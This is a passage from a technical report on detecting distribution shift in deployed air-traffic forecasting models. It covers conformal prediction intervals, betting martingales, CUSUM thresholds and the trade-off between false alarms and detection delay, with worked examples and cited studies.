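A second model may help if it uses different inputs. Wang and colleagues intend their forecasts, which are based on surveillance data, to complement systems based on flight plans. A large gap between the two forecasts would suggest that aircraft aren't following their plans, although it wouldn't show which forecast was more accurate. But models trained on the same data can make the same errors, and two models that had both learned the airlines' old habit would agree on a forecast that was too low. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) lists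 disagreement between models and a model's confidence among the heuristics that may work in some settings but offer no guarantee.

### Prediction intervals and their width

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval around a new forecast. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the basic version. Engineers set aside a calibration set of past forecasts that they did not use to train the model. For each forecast they compute a score, such as the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the forecast and y is the outcome. They then choose a target miss rate a, the share of outcomes they will allow to fall outside the interval.

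With 99 calibration errors and a = 0.10, the engineers sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest. If that is 5 entries, the interval around a forecast of 34 runs from 29 to 39, just below the sector's capacity of 40. If today's error comes from the same process as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The method works for any model and any distribution of errors, though a bad model will have wide intervals. It requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely.

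The 90% is also an average over all afternoons. If one afternoon in ten is stormy, the intervals could contain the outcome on 94% of calm afternoons and only 54% of stormy ones, and still average 90%. The supervisor might reasonably care more about how often the intervals are right on stormy afternoons.

When conditions change, past errors may no longer be a good guide to the next one. Gibbs and Candès therefore adjust the miss rate after each outcome:

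a_(t+1) = a_t + g · (a − err_t)

Here a is still the target, a_t is the miss rate used to set the interval at step t, and err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size g determines how quickly the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès used g = 0.005. With that value and a target of 0.10, each miss lowers a_t by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. Each success raises a_t by 0.0005 and narrows the next interval, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

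They proved that, after T forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + g) / (T · g)

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, because a_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, so misses can't get far ahead of successes. But it takes a long time to become useful. With a_1 = 0.10 and g = 0.005, the limit is 181/T, which doesn't restrict the miss rate over the first 181 forecasts and still allows a rate of up to 28% after 1,000. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 forecasts, or about two years of hourly ones. A larger g would shorten this but make the intervals less stable.

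The method did much better than this worst case when Gibbs and Candès applied it to the volatility of share prices. They compared it with a version that kept the miss rate at 10%, and measured how often each version's intervals contained the outcome over a moving window of 500 trading days. The fixed version failed badly for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's intervals still contained the outcome close to 90% of the time. They highlight four shares for which the fixed version clearly failed, but report that the adaptive version performed well on all 12 they examined.

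Good coverage can hide a failing model. Suppose that actual traffic on stormy afternoons rises to 43 entries while the forecast stays at 34. After enough misses, the interval might widen from 29–39 to 22–46. It now contains the outcome, but it is useless for staffing because it includes both a quiet hour and an overloaded one. Anyone who looks only at the miss rate will conclude that the problem has gone away. In the extreme case, 23 misses in a row push a_t from 0.10 to below zero, and the next interval is infinitely wide, so it contains the outcome whatever the model predicts.

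The assistant should therefore monitor the width of its intervals as well as their coverage. It should compare that width with the width of intervals from similar weather, because a wide interval may only mean that the afternoon is hard to predict. The upper limit matters most to the supervisor, and the assistant should alert her when that limit exceeds the sector's capacity.

The adjusted miss rate a_t is itself a useful warning. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out that updates of this kind accumulate the same evidence as a statistical test, but use it to widen the intervals instead of raising an alert. Rearranging the update rule shows that (a_1 − a_t)/g is the number of misses so far minus the number expected at the target rate. If a_t has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04 with g = 0.005, there have been 12 more misses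 than expected, even though the intervals widened over that period.

This matters for the networks in this field because researchers are already developing such intervals for them. CORDIS, the EU's research portal, summarises AI4REALNET's work up to September 2025 in *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which lists conformal prediction among the project's methods of estimating uncertainty.

### Betting that something has changed

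If engineers check a model's errors every hour with a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises well above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with 1,000 sequences of random data whose distribution never changed. They recalculated a standard test, designed for a 10% false-alarm rate, as each sequence grew to 1,000 observations. The share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10% with this test but stayed below 10% with a test based on betting.

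One way to detect a change is to imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. If the stake becomes very large, something has probably changed. Statisticians call the stake a test martingale because, if nothing has changed, its expected next value equals its present value.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a version built on conformal scores. Each new error first becomes a p-value, roughly the share of calibration errors that are larger. If 4 of the 99 calibration errors exceed today's error, p is between 0.04 and 0.05. The method chooses a value at random within that range, and this makes p uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 as long as the errors are exchangeable. A simple bet on large errors then multiplies the stake by

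1.5 − p

When p is uniform, this factor is 1 on average, so the bet is fair. A very large error multiplies the stake by nearly 1.5, a typical one leaves it about the same, and a very small one halves it.

To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below δ, the monitor raises an alert when the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.01. This follows from Ville's inequality. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 100. If the chance of getting there were above 1%, the plan would return more than the starting stake of 100 × 0.01 = 1 on average. But no plan can have a positive expected profit when all the bets are fair.

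If every error has a p-value of 0.05, each multiplies the stake by 1.45, and the thirteenth takes it to 125. Thirteen errors span three and a quarter hours of 15-minute forecasts, or 13 days of noon forecasts. Even the largest possible errors would take 12 steps to raise an alarm. The 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the monitor's whole lifetime, so if a centre ran 100 such monitors for decades without a real change, it could expect at most one of them to raise a false alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package, uses a stricter limit of 0.1% in an example, so the stake has to reach 1,000.

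The drawback of this guarantee is that the gambler tends to lose money while the forecasts are still working. After 100 ordinary forecasts, the simple bet above typically reduces the stake to about 0.01. Reaching 100 then takes 25 large errors, instead of the 13 needed from the original stake. Prinster and colleagues limit such losses by betting part of the stake on large errors and part on small errors, and holding the rest back.

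They also test the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new bet at every step and adds up the growth of all the bets, so a long quiet period delays detection less. It gives up the lifetime guarantee and ensures only that the average run length, the mean number of checks before a false alarm, is at least the threshold. For 15-minute forecasts, a threshold of 20,000 allows an average of one false alarm in about 208 days.

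Both versions assume that the gambler chooses each bet using only past p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that if the stake could depend on the full data, the game would be fair only if the stake never changed. Both versions also assume that the calibration errors come from normal operations, and that the errors are exchangeable as long as nothing has changed. The last assumption may not hold for a model that keeps learning while in use. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this case, in which the martingale monitors the same model that produces the scores.

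A martingale can also miss a real change. Suppose a model's predictions used to be too high as often as too low, but the supervisor now receives only underestimates, with errors of similar size. The absolute errors have the same distribution as before, so the p-values remain uniform and the stake doesn't grow. Using signed errors would solve this problem, but *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that some changes leave the p-values uniform even when the score is based on full knowledge of the distribution before the change.

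### Errors that come in clusters

Traffic forecast errors are rarely exchangeable. One storm can cause large errors for hours, and forecasts for overlapping periods share some errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the same difficulty with volatile periods. Intervals calibrated on errors from a calm period will be too narrow for a turbulent one.

A temporary cluster of errors can make a martingale grow just as a lasting change would. If each 15-minute forecast during a storm has a p-value of 0.05, a storm of three and a quarter hours can take the stake from 1 to above 100 and trigger an alarm. If the model is handling storms as well as it always has, that alarm is false. The 1% limit doesn't apply in this case because the assumption behind it is false.

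Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing each error by its expected size. Gibbs and Candès did this with share prices, dividing the error by the volatility their model predicted. Similarly, an error of 8 entries is unusual on a calm afternoon, when the standard error is 3, but not on a stormy one, when it is 6. Engineers could also score only one forecast a day, which weakens the link between successive errors but makes detection much slower.

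Timans and colleagues avoid the need for exchangeability by testing a different hypothesis. They define a loss z between 0 and 1 for each forecast, and ask whether its expected value, given everything that has happened so far, ever exceeds a limit ε. The stake after t forecasts is

M_t = (1 + λ_1(z_1 − ε)) · (1 + λ_2(z_2 − ε)) · … · (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

where λ is the size of each bet, chosen before the outcome. The alert again comes at 1/δ. Suppose z is 1 when the forecast is wrong by more than 5 entries and 0 otherwise, with ε = 0.10 and λ = 2. A miss then multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a success by 0.8. Five misses in a row take it from 1 to 172, past the threshold of 100.

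This guarantee holds even if one error makes the next more likely, but the model may not need retraining when an alert occurs. During a storm, the chance of another miss might be 40% given the last few misses, while the average over the year is still 10%. The hypothesis is then false, so the alert is correct. The alert is still useful to the supervisor, who wants to know whether forecasts are reliable this afternoon. Engineers deciding whether to retrain would have to look at a longer period.

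### Harmful and harmless shifts

An exchangeability test reacts to any change in the errors, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alert should instead depend on whether the model's performance has worsened by an amount that matters. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk (its expected loss) by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance.

Their test needs two bounds. Engineers estimate the model's risk on labelled data from before deployment, and compute an upper bound U that allows for sampling error. As new outcomes arrive, the monitor computes a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment, using a method that stays valid however often anyone checks it. The rule is to raise an alert when

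L_t > U + tolerance

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates of the two bounds. The method allows outcomes to arrive late or in batches, and the distribution to keep changing. But it requires a bounded loss and independent data points, and independence is again a problem for traffic.

In their simulations, 1,000 observations from before deployment gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the original risk, and the tolerance was 5 points. With these settings, if a traffic model made large errors 10% of the time before deployment, the lower bound would have to exceed 17.5%.

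The experiments with images show why harm is hard to judge by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag, or shifted horizontally or vertically. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although people would find them the easiest to read. A second experiment used photographs with three levels of artificial fog and a classifier that gave a set of possible labels for each image. Only the thickest fog consistently added more than 5 percentage points to the share of sets that left out the right label. This increase was smaller when the researchers made the sets larger, so vaguer predictions made the failure harder to see, as they had with the adaptive intervals.

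Using the average risk since deployment also slows detection. Suppose a model makes large errors on 10% of its first 1,000 forecasts and 30% from then on. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average doesn't cross 15% until 333 forecasts after the change, and the statistical bounds add a further delay. At one forecast an hour, detection takes at least two weeks. Engineers can shorten the delay by regularly starting new tests, but this causes more false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

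### Detecting harm with few outcomes or none

Amoukou and colleagues adapted this test for cases where outcomes are not available in time. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors from the same inputs, and use past data to find a threshold that separates probable large errors from small ones. The monitor raises an alert if the share of cases above the threshold increases significantly. The second model doesn't need to be accurate as long as it ranks most cases in roughly the right order. In their experiments with tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors.

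To test the method, the researchers withheld some groups from the training data of house-price, bicycle-hire, credit and health models, then gradually reintroduced those groups, creating 7,273 artificial shifts. A test with access to the true errors classed 1,218 of these shifts as harmful by average error but 2,971 by the share of large errors, so the count depends heavily on how harm is defined. The new method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alerts were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alerts were false.

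Real differences between places and years were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data to predict which people in a US state earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alerts were false. The shifts began at observation 3,300, and the method detected those it caught at observation 3,727 on average. An alert from this monitor is therefore fairly strong evidence of a harmful shift, but the absence of an alert is little evidence that the predictions are still reliable.

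Such a monitor can check an evening traffic forecast without waiting until evening. But it uses only the inputs, so it can miss concept drift, just as an input monitor can. The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after deployment, which nobody can check without outcomes.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by requiring at least a few true outcomes. Another model guesses the labels of all the other cases, and the true labels correct for its bias. Suppose that, based on the guessed labels, the monitored model is wrong in 12% of unlabelled cases. In the labelled cases, its error rate is 10% based on the guesses, but its true error rate is 16%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (16 − 10) = 18%. This estimate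 is right on average even if the guesses are poor, but good guesses make it less noisy, so the monitor can raise an alert sooner.

The gain was modest in their experiments. In one, the images grew steadily noisier, and each step had one true label and 15 guessed ones. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alert at about step 760, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raised one at about 800, and a monitor without any labels never did. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. The monitors were allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that to 1% would lengthen the delays. The approach is most useful where labels are expensive, as in hospitals. It helps less with traffic counts, which are cheap but arrive late, because guessed labels don't make the true ones arrive sooner.

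### Finding the cause of a shift

Prinster and colleagues try to keep the speed of martingales without raising alerts for harmless changes in the inputs. Their system, WATCH, runs two martingales side by side, one on the inputs alone and the other on the prediction errors. When the input martingale detects a shift, the system starts to reweight the calibration errors so that they match the new mix of inputs. The weight of a calibration case with inputs x is proportional to

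w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which a classifier estimates by learning to tell new inputs from old ones.

Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, who were well represented in the training data, the reweighted errors should still look normal, so the system raises no alert. If it admits many more elderly patients than the training data contained, there are too few similar cases to reweight, so both martingales grow. If a new strain of bacteria makes children unusually ill, the errors become abnormal although the patient data look the same, so only the error martingale grows. This pattern suggests concept drift, but the input martingale may have missed a shift in the data.

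To test harmless shifts, the researchers used data on Americans' medical expenses and changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. The intervals still contained at least 90% of outcomes, but an ordinary martingale raised an alert. WATCH did not, and it also made its intervals narrower. With photographs, slight changes in brightness set off the ordinary martingale but not WATCH, which did raise an alert when most of the images were severely altered.

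To measure how quickly each method detects a change, they created concept drift in three datasets and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alert. For Podkopaev and Ramdas, it shows the range across two types of prediction interval.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
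| Medical expenses | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

The martingales were at least three times as fast, and the reweighting in WATCH added almost no time. But the methods partly test for different things. A martingale reacts to any change in the distribution of errors, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas responds only to evidence that the average risk has risen. The advantage shrank when the researchers instead set the average run length to 20,000 for all methods. On the bicycle data, the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas then took 154 observations and WATCH took 156.

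With 15-minute forecasts, collecting 116 to 190 observations takes 29 to 48 hours, so the supervisor would still do better to watch the revisions to her forecast.

Correlated errors are also a problem for WATCH. Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that their weighted p-values were independent whenever the weights were correct. They later found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that, once the past values are known, their order must not help to predict the next value. They report that their experiments are unaffected because the hypothesis they test treats observations as independent. Traffic doesn't meet the added condition, because errors from the last hour predict the next hour's errors better than errors from last month do.

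## Setting the threshold: false alarms against late detection

Every monitor described so far raises an alert when some number crosses a chosen threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, treats the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay as the central problem in designing a monitor. The survey also shows how much the sampling rate affects the length of a delay, since 60 samples take two months to collect at one a day but one second at 60 a second.

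### Average run length

Let T be the number of checks up to and including the one that raises an alert. If nothing ever changes, that alert is false, and the average run length is the expected value of T:

ARL₀ = E_∞[T]

The subscript ∞ means that the change never comes. If the change is already present at the first check, the average run length is ARL₁ = E₀[T]. Engineers want ARL₀ to be long and ARL₁ to be short.

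Most real changes happen after a monitor has been running for a while. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, a better measure of delay is therefore E_ν[T − ν | T > ν], the expected wait after a change at check ν if no false alarm came first. Lorden's 1971 criterion takes the worst value of this delay over every possible time of change and every possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero, its minimum. The standard tables assume the sum starts at zero, so they slightly overstate the typical delay.

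A false alarm can come well before the average run length has passed. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* notes that for a simple chart the standard deviation of the run length is about as large as its mean. Half of all false alarms then come before 70% of the average has passed, and nearly one in ten comes before 10% of it. An operator who gets a false alarm on the first morning can't conclude from that alone that the threshold is wrong.

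### Twenty sectors, one check every 15 minutes

The CUSUM monitor in the earlier example has an allowance k of 0.5 and a threshold h of 5. If it watches for both upward and downward shifts, it raises a false alarm every 465 checks on average, according to the software company SAS. It detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 10.4 checks and a shift of two after 4.0. The table gives these figures, and those for other thresholds, in hours, assuming a check every 15 minutes.

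| h | Between false alarms, one sector | Between false alarms, 20 independent sectors | Delay, shift of one standard deviation | Delay, shift of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 41.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 116 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 319 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

If each sector produces one false alarm every 116 hours, a supervisor responsible for 20 sectors would get one every 5.8 hours, which is more than one per eight-hour shift. The same rate seems tolerable for a single sector, where it means one false alarm in nearly five days.

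The delay is worse. In the supervisor's sector, a shift of one standard deviation adds 2 entries per quarter-hour, or 8 an hour. The sector would then receive 42 entries instead of the forecast 34, above its capacity of 40. If the shift begins at 13:00, just as the assistant issues its forecast for 15:00, the alert comes on average at 15:36. By then, every two-hour forecast issued up to 13:36 has already come due. A shift of two standard deviations would produce an alert at about 14:00, which leaves an hour to find another controller team.

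Lowering h doesn't solve the problem for the two-hour forecast. At h = 2, the delay is still 1.1 hours, and the 20 sectors together raise a false alarm about every 14 minutes, or slightly more than one per check.

The columns grow at very different rates. Each unit added to h multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two checks to the delay, because after a shift of one standard deviation the sum rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per check. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives an approximation that explains the first of these rates. For a monitor that looks for change in one direction,

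ARL₀ ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives an average of 938 observations between false alarms, close to the 931 in the SAS tables. Adding a second sum to detect decreases halves that average. A supervisor who worries only about overload can therefore drop the downward sum and double the time between false alarms, with almost no effect on the detection delay. The downward sum is still useful to the engineers because it will detect a feed that loses half its flights.

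A different alarm rule would not help the supervisor much. Bourazas cites a proof by Moustakides that CUSUM, with k set to half the shift, has the shortest ARL₁ for that shift among all charts with the same ARL₀. The proof assumes independent data, but it suggests that she should look for different data, such as the revisions to her forecast, instead of a better formula for the same counts.

The exception is large, sudden changes, which a simpler chart can detect sooner. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares CUSUM with a chart that reacts only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal. The simpler chart takes 44 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, against 10.4 for CUSUM, but only 2.0 to detect a shift of three, against 2.6 for CUSUM. Engineers often run both charts and get the false alarms of both. The chapter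 also shows that the head start mentioned earlier, with the sum starting at 2.5 instead of zero, cuts CUSUM's delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while ARL₀ falls only from 465 to 430. This helps only if the change is present when the monitor starts, for example when engineers restart it after a repair that didn't work.

### When errors are correlated

All these figures assume independent observations. Bourazas shows what happens otherwise, using a threshold that should give an ARL₀ of 200 for a monitor in one direction. If each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the true figure is 38. With a check every 15 minutes, the monitor would raise a false alarm every nine and a half hours instead of every 50. One high value tends to bring others with it, and CUSUM adds them all up as though each were fresh evidence. (A correlation of −0.5 has the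 opposite effect and raises the figure to 743.)

The standard remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and monitor only the residual, the part the prediction misses. The residuals are roughly independent, so the tables apply again. But this also removes part of any lasting shift, because the prediction adapts to it. With a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.58 standard deviations of the residuals. At h = 5, the delay for a shift of that size is between 17 and 38 checks in the SAS tables, or between four and ten hours, compared with 10 checks for the full shift.

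The alternative is to keep the original errors and take the threshold from past data. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) and *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) both do this by block resampling. For traffic, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect forecast errors from a period in which, as far as anyone knows, nothing changed.
2. Cut the record into blocks of consecutive values, draw blocks at random with replacement, and join them into a long artificial record.
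3. Run CUSUM on it with a trial threshold and note how many checks pass before the alert.
4. Repeat many times and take the average. If it is below the target ARL₀, raise the threshold; if it is above, lower it.

Resampling in blocks preserves the correlation between errors, which resampling single values would destroy. Each block should last longer than the errors stay correlated. For traffic, whole days seem sensible because they keep all the errors from one storm together.

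*Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) sets a separate threshold for each number of checks since the sum was last at zero. A sum of 4 is much more unusual after three checks than after thirty, and a single threshold can't account for that difference.

Engineers can also replay past days in order, with the original late data and feed outages, and count the alerts on days that experienced supervisors consider ordinary. They can measure the detection delay by adding an artificial shift to the record and timing the alert. Replay needs fewer assumptions than resampling, but more data. Three summers contain 2,208 quarter-hours between 14:00 and 16:00, so a monitor with an ARL₀ of 465 would raise about five false alarms. That is too few to distinguish it reliably from a monitor with an ARL₀ of 300. Resampling gives smoother results from the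 same afternoons, but it can't add a kind of storm that none of them contained. Both methods will set the threshold too high if the record includes a real change that nobody noticed.

### Many sectors and many inputs

To return to one false alarm every 116 hours across 20 sectors, a centre needs an ARL₀ of about 9,300 checks in each sector. Bourazas's approximation gives a threshold of about 8 for this ARL₀, which raises the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation to 16 checks, or 4.1 hours.

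*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, suggests that users may care less about the number of false alarms than about their share of all alerts. The expected share is called the false discovery rate. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) replaces the fixed threshold with a procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg that limits this rate. At each check, every sector gets a p-value, the chance of a sum at least as large as its present one if nothing has changed. The procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

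p_(i) ≤ i · q / N

where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. Every sector up to that one gets an alert.

With 20 sectors and q = 10%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.013 and 0.018, and the rest are above 0.1. All four sectors get an alert, while a Bonferroni correction at the same level would use 0.005 throughout and flag only two. The procedure flags sectors more readily when several look abnormal at once, which suits storms because they can affect many sectors together. However, the guarantee as stated there assumes independent tests, which may not hold here because neighbouring sectors exchange traffic.

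*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that under continuous monitoring, if nothing has changed and the user stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%. A procedure can avoid this by becoming stricter over time, but then it is slow to detect late changes, as the review also notes. The 2025 paper proposes the criterion "error over patience", which measures errors relative to how long monitoring has run. This seems better suited to a control room, because a false alarm after a quiet month is easier to accept than one after an hour.

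When 200 data streams feed one model, running fewer tests may be simpler. If one weather service supplies 30 of the streams, a single fault there will disturb all 30, and the engineers need one alert that identifies the service.

### Persistence, clearing and time of day

A common way to suppress false alarms is a persistence rule that raises an alert only after several abnormal checks in a row. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of looking abnormal when nothing has changed, and the checks are independent. On average, a single abnormal result then occurs every 20 checks, but three in a row occur only every 8,420 checks, or about every 88 days if checks run every 15 minutes.

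Correlation between checks removes most of this gain. If an abnormal check is followed by another half the time, three in a row occur about once every 160 checks, or every 40 hours. The rule then reduces false alarms by a factor of 8 instead of 421.

A persistence rule that requires three abnormal checks in a row also delays real alerts by at least two checks, and by more if the change is moderate. If a change gives each check an independent 50% chance of being abnormal, it takes an average of 2 checks to get the first abnormal one, but 14 to get three in a row. CUSUM already accumulates evidence, so adding a persistence rule to it mostly adds delay. Some charts instead use patterns to trigger extra alerts, such as the Western Electric rules, which react to a long run of values on the same side of the average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such rules also dramatically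 shorten the time between false alarms.

An alert also needs a rule for when it ends. If the assistant warns the supervisor whenever the forecast exceeds 40 entries, and the forecast goes 41, 39, 41, 40, 42, the warning will flicker on and off. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which uses separate levels for raising and clearing an alert. The warning might appear above 40 and disappear only below 37.

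CUSUM needs more care because the sum keeps rising for as long as a change lasts. If a shift of one standard deviation persists for four hours after the alert, the sum climbs from about 5 to about 13. It then takes another four hours of normal traffic to fall back to 5, so the supervisor would still see an alert hours after the change ended. Resetting the sum to zero at each alert avoids this, but a lasting change then produces a new alert about every 2.6 hours, with no alert showing in between. It is better to keep the sum running but cap it, as the non-restarting charts in the 2012 paper do. With a cap of 6 and a clearing level of 2, the alert ends about two hours after traffic returns to normal.

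Thresholds can also vary with the time of day. Standardising the data accounts for differences in traffic variability, but late detection also does more harm at some hours than at others. At three in the morning, 8 extra entries an hour would leave the sector far below capacity. Suppose the engineers use h = 4 during the eight busiest hours and h = 6 for the rest. Ignoring the moments when the threshold switches, a sector then gets a false alarm every 4.1 days, compared with every 4.8 days at a constant h = 5. The monitor detects a shift of one standard deviation half an hour sooner in the busy hours and half an hour later in the other hours.

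### When most alerts are false

Even a monitor with good error rates can be wrong most of the time if real changes are rare. Suppose that 1% of periods contain a real change, and that the monitor raises an alert in 95% of those and in 5% of the others. In 10,000 periods there are 100 real changes, of which it detects 95. Among the 9,900 periods without a change it raises 495 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right is

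95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

If the monitor caught all 100 changes, the share of alarms that reflect real changes would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, with detection still at 95%, would raise that share to 66%.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the weather. On stormy afternoons, real changes might occur in 20% of periods, and 83% of the same monitor's alerts would then be correct. The assistant could reasonably give the same statistic more weight when storms are forecast, although this relies on an accurate forecast.

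A monitor can be useful even if only 16% of its alerts are right. After an alert, a real change is 16 times as likely as it was before, and without an alert the chance is only about one in 1,900. Whether five false alarms for each real one are too many depends on how much disruption or harm each false alarm causes, including whether operators stop responding to alerts.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

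Let p be the probability, given the data, that a real change has occurred. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and B the harm that an alert prevents if the change is real. An alert is worthwhile if p · B exceeds (1 − p) · C, which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

If preventing the harm is worth 20 false alarms, the assistant should raise an alert whenever the chance that the alert is correct is above 4.8%. The monitor's alerts are correct 16% of the time, so it easily meets this threshold. If preventing the harm is worth only four false alarms, the threshold rises to 20% and the monitor falls short. The break-even point is 5.2 false alarms, which is the monitor's 495 false alarms divided by its 95 correct alerts.

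For a monitor that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a long-run cost to minimise:

cost = C · (number of false alarms) + D · (hours of delay)

where D is the cost of one hour in which a real change goes undetected. SAS calls this approach economic design. As an example, suppose that a real shift of one standard deviation begins in the sector once every ten days. The table gives the cost over ten days, counted in false alarms, for three values of D.

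| h | False alarms | Hours of delay | Cost if D = 2C | Cost if D = 5C | Cost if D = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.3 | 1.6 | 19.5 | 24.3 | 32.3 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 16.2 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 16.2 | 31.7 |

The best of these thresholds is 6 if an hour's delay is as bad as two false alarms, 5 if it is as bad as five, and 4 if it is as bad as ten. The total harm from delays and false alarms changes fairly little near the best threshold, so a rough estimate of D is enough. A default of h = 5 is a reasonable guess, but choosing it also means guessing D.

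The engineers can supply the false-alarm rates, the delays and perhaps an estimate of how often real changes occur, but not the costs C and D. Supervisors know how long it takes to check an alert and what they neglect meanwhile. The organisation that runs the service, with its safety staff, has to estimate the cost of an overloaded sector or a needless diversion, and it should record the estimate and who approved it. If nobody does this, whoever enters the threshold sets the ratio of the two costs without realising it. It is probably easier to ask supervisors how many false alarms they would accept to learn of a change an hour earlier than to ask them for either cost in money.

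Some organisations will refuse to put a monetary value on a safety risk. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the usual alternative: fix a limit on the loss from false alarms and then minimise the loss from delay, or the reverse. Organisations still have to trade one loss against the other when they choose the limit. For example, a centre that tolerates only one false alarm a week from its 20 sectors is accepting a delay of more than four hours in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

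Both approaches treat every hour of delay as equally harmful. But the supervisor's spare team goes home at 13:00, so an alert at 12:50 is far more useful to her than one at 13:10. The threshold therefore needs to depend on the decision she has to make.

### Fixed cut-offs

Many organisations use a conventional threshold instead. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the 0.10 and 0.25 cut-offs for the population stability index to Lewis, who also named the index in a 1994 work on credit scoring. Lewis recommended further investigation above 0.10 and possibly a new model above 0.25, but he did not link either number to a particular size of change or to expected sampling variation. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses a stricter version that labels 0.1 moderate and 0.2 severe, but advises users to reconsider the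 cut-offs in light of the model's performance.

The numbers also came from banking, where a high PSI has very different consequences. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that at an American bank it can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve. There is no obvious reason that a threshold suited to those consequences would suit a supervisor who only needs to refresh a forecast.

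Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes, first with no change in the population and then with a change whose true PSI was 0.1. With ten bins, the PSI reached 0.25 in the following shares of datasets.

| Cases | No change | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

In simulation with 50 cases, the rule would trigger a new model 23.6% of the time when nothing had changed. The chi-squared approximation gives only 19% for the same setting. At a cut-off of 0.2, it gives a false-alarm rate of 35% for 50 cases and about 2% for 100, and these figures are probably too low as well.

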